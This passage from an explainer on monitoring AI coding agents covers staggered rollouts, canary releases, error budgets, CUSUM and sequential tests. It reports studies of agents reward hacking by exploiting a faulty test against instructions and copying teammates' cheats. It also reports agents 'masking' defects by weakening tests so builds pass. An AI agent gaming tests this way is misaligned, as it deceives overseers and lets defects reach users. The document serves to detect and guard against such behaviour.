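The company should analyse teams by their assigned date, even if some start early or hardly use the agents. Regrouping teams by their actual use would let them select their own group again, which could bias the comparison. Keeping the assigned groups does make the measured effect smaller than the true one. For example, suppose using agents raises the risk per deployment from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase. If agents account for 80% of deployments in teams that have them and 20% in teams that should be waiting, the average risks are 2.8% and 2.2%, so the measured increase is only 27%. The company can estimate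 the size of this gap from its weekly records of AI use.

Even when adoption dates are assigned by lottery, one team's adoption can affect other teams. If several teams share a service or a group of reviewers, the company can assign them all the same adoption date. It then has to analyze each cluster of teams as a single unit, so 40 teams in 20 clusters will usually give a less precise estimate than 40 teams assigned dates separately.

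Managers may worry about continuing the rollout while evidence of harm accumulates. They can decide in advance to delay the next group if failures among teams with agents pass a threshold. A delay also gives the company more time to compare teams with and without agents.

If every team in a company already has agents, the same design can test the next step, such as letting agents merge low-risk changes without human review. The teams that wait would keep their agents and current rules, so the company would learn whether the extra autonomy makes deployments riskier, but it could no longer learn how adopting agents had affected its failure rate.

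## Monitoring AI agents for timely warning

Weekly incident counts are slow to show a decline in reliability, and AI agents can do a lot of damage in a week. Suppose agents make 160 of the example company's 400 weekly deployments and take 20,000 actions a week to do so, such as running a command or editing a file. That is about 120 an hour around the clock. These actions give the company much more data than 8 or 12 incidents a week, but also give a faulty agent many more chances to break something.

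Developers tend to make different mistakes, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same one. When the company updates the model, every team's agents change on the same day, so no team remains on the old version for comparison.

### Model and permission changes

The company should record the date of each new model and each change to the agents' permissions, tools or standing instructions, and treat each as a separate intervention. Permissions are easy to overlook, but letting agents merge changes without human review may increase both the number of deployments and the risk of each one. The company should not make such a change in the same week as a model update.

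An organization switching to a new model can keep a comparison group by giving the new model only a random 10% of tasks at first. Suppose 2% of the old model's actions end in an error, and in one week it takes 18,000 actions while the new model takes 2,000. If the new model's error rate is 3%, it will make about 60 errors and the old model about 360. If the two models were equally reliable, the new model would be expected to make only 10% of those 420 errors, or 42. The excess is nearly three standard deviations. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because one early mistake can cause errors in every later step of a task.

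### Failures that spread between agents

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the only way to pass it was to exploit the fault, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. That rose to 94% when agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, but was 4% when the record held only honest work.

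Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

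The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments show convincingly that agents' failures can be far from independent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in ordinary work.

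An agent that cheats by writing code that passes its tests without working may well cause an incident. If agents' incidents always came in groups of four, the variance of the weekly count would be four times the Poisson figure, and a control chart with ordinary limits would give many false alarms. Testing a single agent can also miss the problem, so a trial of a new model should include the shared records that its agents will see in normal use.

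### Minutes to hours: trial releases

The company needs to monitor agents on three timescales. Within minutes or hours, it has to stop individual bad releases. Over days or weeks, it can learn whether agents' work is becoming riskier, and over a few quarters it can estimate how much of the change in reliability AI has caused.

The fastest check is a canary, a trial release that sends a small part of the live traffic to the new version while the old version serves the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers then check whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the old version. ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) distinguishes this from checking whether the canary is healthy in absolute terms. Because both versions run at the same time, a busy hour or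 a network fault usually affects them equally.

Canaries detect large faults quickly. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes a canary at a streaming company that compared how often videos started successfully on the old and new versions. It took less than a second to reveal a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

Smaller faults are much harder to see. Suppose the example company's payment service handles 100,000 requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail. A 5% canary receives 5,000 of them, so about 5 would normally fail. A version that fails 1% of requests would produce about 50 failures an hour and be obvious within minutes. One that fails 0.15% would produce 7 or 8 an hour, which could easily be chance.

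Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's results. A company that releases many times a day must therefore keep each canary short, so it can catch only fairly large faults. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that more than 80% of service releases at the food business CloudKitchens go through a canary. Dauginis and Chen recommend canaries as a guard against bad AI-written code, although they had not yet seen code quality decline.

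Introducing canaries can distort the incident record. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). If the example company adopted canaries along with its agents and they prevented the same share of incidents in case B, it would have 9 incidents a week instead of 12. Its change failure rate would be 2.25%, up only slightly from 2%, although the code would be just as risky as without canaries. The company should therefore count releases that fail their canary as well as incidents.

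Honeycomb relies more on speed. Its hourly deployments limit how long a bad change stays live, but every user receives the change at once. Feature flags also limit the damage by letting engineers switch off a single change without reversing the whole deployment.

### Error-budget alerts

Some faults pass the canary and appear only under full traffic. An error budget is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the service can fail 0.1% of its requests. The burn rate is how fast the service is using this budget, where a rate of 1 would use it up in exactly 30 days. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends these starting points:

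| Burn rate | Measured over | Budget used | Failed requests, for a 99.9% target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | 1.44% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | 0.6% | Page an engineer |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | 0.1% | Open a ticket |

There are 720 hours in 30 days, so an hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. Google also checks a shorter window, such as the last five minutes for the one-hour alert, so that the alert stops soon after the problem does. The method works poorly for services with little traffic. At 10 requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget.

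These alerts limit the damage from each failure, but they can miss a rise in the failure rate. Suppose each of the example company's incidents lasts less than an hour and uses 0.5% of the monthly budget. Incidents would then use about 9% of the budget in a baseline month and 26% in case B. None of the alerts would sound in a typical month of case B, because even three days of incidents would use only about 2.6% of the budget. The company needs a slower chart to notice that incidents have tripled.

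### Days to weeks: charts by author type

Honeycomb advises companies to monitor what agents' code does in production rather than how many tokens or steps an agent used to write it. For this, it suggests labelling running code with the pull request and agent session that produced it. A company can then keep a separate cumulative chart for agent-authored deployments.

A separate chart for agents helps most when only the agents have become riskier. Suppose the agents' risk per deployment doubles from 2% to 4% while everyone else's stays at 2%. Total incidents rise from 8 to 11.2 a week, and agent-authored ones from 3.2 to 6.4. The formula for information per week gives 1.24 units for the agents' chart and 0.57 for the combined chart, so the agents' chart would signal about twice as fast. The company has no record of agents from before it adopted them, so the expected number of agent incidents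 has to come from its old incident rate or its frozen risk model.

A simpler test compares agents with people over the same period. Suppose agents make 40% of deployments, and 13 of the last 20 incidents began with an agent's deployment. If agents' deployments were no riskier than the others, the expected number would be 8. The chance of 13 or more is

P(X ≥ 13) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(20−k), summed from k = 13 to 20

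which is about 2%. C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 20.

A busy season doesn't bias this comparison, because the total number of deployments cancels out. Even if the total doubles, agents that still make 40% of deployments should still cause 40% of incidents if their deployments are as risky as the others. Lindon and Malek prove more generally that when a changing influence multiplies both groups' failure rates equally, it does not affect which group the next failure is likely to come from.

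The best estimate from these data is that one agent's deployment is 2.8 times as risky as another's [(13/0.4) / (7/0.6)], with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 8.2. But the test depends on several assumptions.

**The calculation assumes that agents and people do equally risky work.** Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that agents in public Python projects mostly handled repetitive, well-structured tasks. The agents' merged changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most differences were not statistically significant. If agents get the easier work, a simple comparison makes them look safer than they are. The company can replace the 40% with the agents' share of predicted risk. If their deployments carry 30% of that risk, the chance of 13 or more incidents falls to about 0.1%.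 If they carry 50%, it rises to 13%.

The calculation assumes that staff record both groups' incidents equally well. If they record every agent incident but only 70% of the other group's, agents would account for 49% of recorded incidents even if both groups were equally risky. The chance of 13 or more recorded agent incidents would then be about 11%.

**The calculation assumes that incidents are independent.** Suppose five of the agents' 13 incidents came from one mistake that agents had copied from each other. Counting those five as one leaves 9 agent incidents out of 16, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

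The test also can't detect harm that affects both groups. If agents overload the reviewers and everyone's deployments become riskier, the agents' share of incidents may not change.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

The 2% probability is correct only if the company decided in advance to test after 20 incidents. If someone tests every day and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. For normally distributed data, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 5 equally spaced tests as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, and with 20 it is 25%. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, warn that this practice, often called data peeking, can make false positives much more likely.

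*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers, hoping to catch faults early, repeatedly ran canary tests that were valid only if run once. Netflix invested in tests that developers could check continuously, because telling them to wait would have left users exposed to faults for longer.

The oldest such method is the sequential probability ratio test. Like the CUSUM, it adds up the evidence for one rate over another, but it never resets to zero. Suppose the company wants to know whether agents' deployments are twice as risky as others. If they are, 57.1% of incidents should come from agents, because 0.4 × 2 / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) = 0.571. If the risks are equal, the figure is 40%. The test starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after each incident:

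- An incident from an agent multiplies the ratio by 0.571/0.4, or 1.429.
- Any other incident multiplies it by 0.429/0.6, or 0.714.

If the ratio ever reaches 20, the company concludes that agents are riskier. At equal risk, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.429 + 0.6 × 0.714 = 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs. Because the ratio also starts at 1 and never falls below zero, it then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, even if someone checks the ratio after every incident.

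After 13 agent incidents and 7 others, the ratio is 1.429^13 × 0.714^7, or about 9.8. This is below 20, so the company should keep collecting data, even though the one-time test gave a probability of 2%. If agents really are twice as risky, the ratio will reach 20 after about 50 incidents on average, which takes four to five weeks. The company can also stop if the ratio falls to 0.2, with at most a 20% chance of missing a real doubling of risk.

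The test works best when the company has guessed the size of the difference correctly. Always-valid tests avoid the guess by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible differences. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed always-valid p-values and confidence intervals for online experiments that people watch continuously. With Lindon and Malek's formula and equal weight on every possible share of incidents, the evidence from 13 out of 20 is only 3.3, against the same threshold of 20. Allowing the company to look at any time also widens the 95% interval for the risk ratio from 1.0–8.2 to 0.7–13.

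When failures take time to appear, a new version may look less reliable because it crashes sooner, even if it doesn't crash more often. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) compares the total failures each version would have produced by the current date and does not predict later ones. An early difference between two versions may therefore shrink as slower failures arrive.

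A sequential test suits a question that will eventually be settled, such as whether to adopt a new model. The CUSUM is suited to permanent monitoring because its running total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

### Validating a leading indicator

Severe incidents are too rare to give early warning, so the company needs leading indicators, which are more frequent measurements that predict such incidents. Failed builds are a natural candidate because a build can fail hours before a change reaches users. A build turns code into a working program and usually runs automated tests on it.

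A frequent measurement helps only if it changes enough when incident risk changes. Suppose 10% of the 400 weekly deployments have a failed first build, and incidents rise by half. If these 40 failures also rise by half, they provide five times as much information as the 8 incidents expected at the old risk. If they rise by only 20%, they provide slightly less information than the incidents.

The company can test an indicator on its baseline data by checking whether deployments with failed builds caused more incidents later. It should fit the relationship on some weeks and check it on others. It has to repeat the check after adopting agents, because a relationship that held for code written by people may not hold for AI-written code. The table gives an invented result for the baseline year and for 26 weeks of case B.

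| | Baseline deployments | Baseline incidents | Case B deployments | Incidents predicted in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First build failed | 1,040 | 62 (6.0%) | 2,080 | 124 |
| First build passed | 9,360 | 146 (1.6%) | 8,320 | 130 |
| Total | 10,400 | 208 (2.0%) | 10,400 | 254 (2.4%) |

In the baseline year, deployments with a failed first build were almost four times as likely to cause an incident. In case B, the share of failed builds doubles to 20%, which the company would notice within days. If the baseline relationship still held, the company would expect 254 incidents, but it has 312. The rise in failed builds therefore gave a useful early warning but predicted fewer than half of the 104 extra incidents.

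Two plausible indicators can also disagree. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied a year of code changes at a large technology company, using records of which code AI had generated as developers worked. The table compares AI-generated changes to C++ code with human-written ones.

| Measure | AI relative to human |
|---|---|
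| Review comments that must be resolved | 1.92 times |
| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Errors found by sanitizers, which check running programs | About 1.3 times |
| Reverted changes | About 0.9 times |

AI-generated code failed builds more often but was reverted less often, so a company that monitored only one of these measures could draw the wrong conclusion about reliability. Tran and colleagues think reviewers and automated checks catch the serious faults before release, which would explain the pattern. But engineers may also fix faulty AI changes with another change instead of reverting them.

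The comparison is observational, and differences in the work could affect every measure. The median AI change had 89 changed lines, compared with 33 for human changes, so the higher number of build failures per change may be partly due to size. None of the measures counts incidents. The study also found a slower kind of harm that build failures and reverts would not have revealed. Over the year, computing use grew about 5% more in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more.

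### When agents hide defects

An indicator becomes less reliable when agents can influence it. If a build fails because a test has found a defect, an agent can fix the code or weaken the test. Either change makes the build pass, but weakening the test lets the defect reach users.

Alenezi's simulation includes this behaviour, called masking. In the high-capability team, people still wrote the code, while agents repaired most failed builds, wrote extra tests and sped up releases. With a masking rate of 15%, the change failure rate fell only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.7%. But failed deployments rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week, and defects reaching production from 0.026 to 0.036 per change. Strong tests made the team more vulnerable in one respect, because they found more defects for the agents to hide.

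Alenezi ran the model with many combinations of settings to find where the benefit reverses. The table shows the share of combinations in which agents lowered the high-capability team's change failure rate.

| Masking rate | Agents lowered the change failure rate |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 100% |
| 10% to 15% | 72% |
| 20% or more | 2.5% |

The benefit therefore reverses at a masking rate somewhere between 15% and 20%. Failure intensity, the number of failed deployments per week, gets worse at lower masking rates. At rates of 10% to 15%, agents reduced it in only 13% of combinations. These thresholds depend on the model's other assumptions, and nobody has measured how often real agents mask defects. Vaid's results suggest that the masking rate could rise suddenly if agents see each other's shortcuts.

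A company can measure its own masking rate by taking a random sample of agents' repairs and running the original tests on the repaired code. An engineer then has to read the failures, because the original test may have been wrong. If 12 of 100 repairs hid a defect, the 95% interval would be about 6% to 20%, too wide to tell whether the agents were helping. A sample of 400 with the same proportion would narrow it to about 9% to 16%. Alenezi also recommends requiring human approval before agents change or disable tests, and tracking the defects that escape after agents' repairs.

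### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are so serious that the company wants to know their rate before it has seen any. If each action has a probability p of a severe failure, the chance of n actions without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives approximately

n = 3 / p

To exclude a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 actions with 95% confidence, the company needs about 30,000 actions without a severe failure, by the rule of three. Its agents take that many in a week and a half.

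However, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean two severe failures a week at the company's volume. If the company can accept only one a year, the rate has to be about 1 in a million, and ruling out a higher rate would take 3 million actions without a severe failure, or nearly three years. The company will probably have replaced the model several times by then. It can't rely on a clean record alone to justify giving agents dangerous permissions, so it also has to limit the damage a failure could do.

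Even 30,000 clean actions may be weaker evidence than they seem. If they come from 600 tasks of 50 actions each, and the actions within a task tend to succeed or fail together, the company effectively has only 600 observations. The rule then excludes only failure rates above 1 in 200 tasks. If monitoring would catch only half of all severe failures, the company needs twice as many actions. The actions must also resemble the ones the company is worried about, because harmless file searches, however many, are almost no evidence about the risk of deleting a database.

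### A monitoring plan for the example company

The company can combine these methods in one plan. It assumes 400 deployments a week, 160 of them by agents, and an expected risk of 2% per deployment.

| Measure | Chart or test | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests, new release against old | Sequential canary test | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 | Release team |
| Failed requests, whole service | Error-budget alerts | Burn rate of 14.4 over 1 hour or 6 over 6 hours | On-call engineer |
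| Action errors, new model against old | Always-valid test | Evidence of 20 | Agent platform team |
| Agents' repairs that hide a defect | Sample of 400 each quarter | 10% | Testing team |
| All incidents | CUSUM for a 50% rise | 2 to investigate, 4 to restrict agents | Head of reliability |
| Agent-authored incidents | CUSUM for a doubling | 2 to investigate, 4 to restrict agents | Head of reliability |
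| Checkout failures | Deployments between failures | Gap of 78 or fewer | Head of reliability |
| Share of incidents recorded | Tracker against rollback logs, each quarter | Fall of 10 percentage points | Incident manager |
| Effect of a new permission | Randomised start dates | Planned analysis after three quarters | Analyst outside the AI programme |

The canary needs a much higher threshold than the other tests because the company runs it so often. At a likelihood ratio threshold of 20, up to 5% of harmless releases could cause a false alarm, or up to 20 a week. At a threshold of 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, or about one every two and a half weeks.

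Together, the two CUSUMs will trigger an unnecessary investigation about every four or five months, which seems acceptable when each investigation takes only a few days. The person responsible for the CUSUMs needs the authority to restrict agents without first persuading the people who introduced them.

If users are being harmed, engineers should roll back the faulty release immediately and investigate afterwards. For other alarms, they can work through the possible explanations in this order:

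1. **Data.** They look for duplicate reports, late filings, missing labels and changes in how staff or agents record incidents.
2. **Volume.** They check the number of deployments, the number of changes in each one and the mix of services affected.
3. **Cause.** They compare agents with people and new models with old ones, then check the dated list of model, permission and other changes.

The company's response should match what it finds. If agents are no riskier per deployment but the company can't handle the extra incidents, it can cap their deployments. If the problem is confined to one service or kind of task, the company can restrict agents there or require a second reviewer. If the problem began with a new model or permission, the company can return to the previous one.

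Suppose the example company has just assigned a random half of its agents' tasks to a new model. That week it records 18 incidents, and the CUSUM for all incidents rises from 0 to 3.3. Engineers find that two reports describe the same failure, which leaves 17 incidents. They also find that 100 deployments from a new release system were missing from the dashboard, which raises the expected number of incidents from 8 to 10. Both corrections together lower the CUSUM to 1.9, just below the threshold for an investigation.

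However, the engineers have already looked further and found that 12 of the 17 incidents came from agents, which still made 40% of deployments. If all deployments were equally risky, agents would account for at least 12 of the incidents about 1% of the time. Ten of those 12 came from the new model, which made half of the agents' deployments. If the agents' deployments were all equally risky, the new model would account for at least 10 of the 12 about 2% of the time. Both percentages make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the engineers tried several comparisons and some of the failures may share a cause.

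Returning to the old model causes little disruption, so the company doesn't need stronger evidence to do it. It moves the new model's tasks back, leaves the agents running and looks for faulty code that several agents may have copied. Vaid's experiments suggest two further precautions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes from such an agent cheated 39% of the time. Warnings that honest agents posted in the team chat also helped. When nobody warned the team, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheater. With one warning in the chat, only 12 did, and with two warnings, only 2. A note that an honest agent left in the shared record made almost no difference. The company therefore restarts its agents' sessions and posts a warning about the fault in their team chat.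 It then tries the new model again on 10% of low-risk tasks, with a new sequential test and a stopping rule that it sets beforehand.
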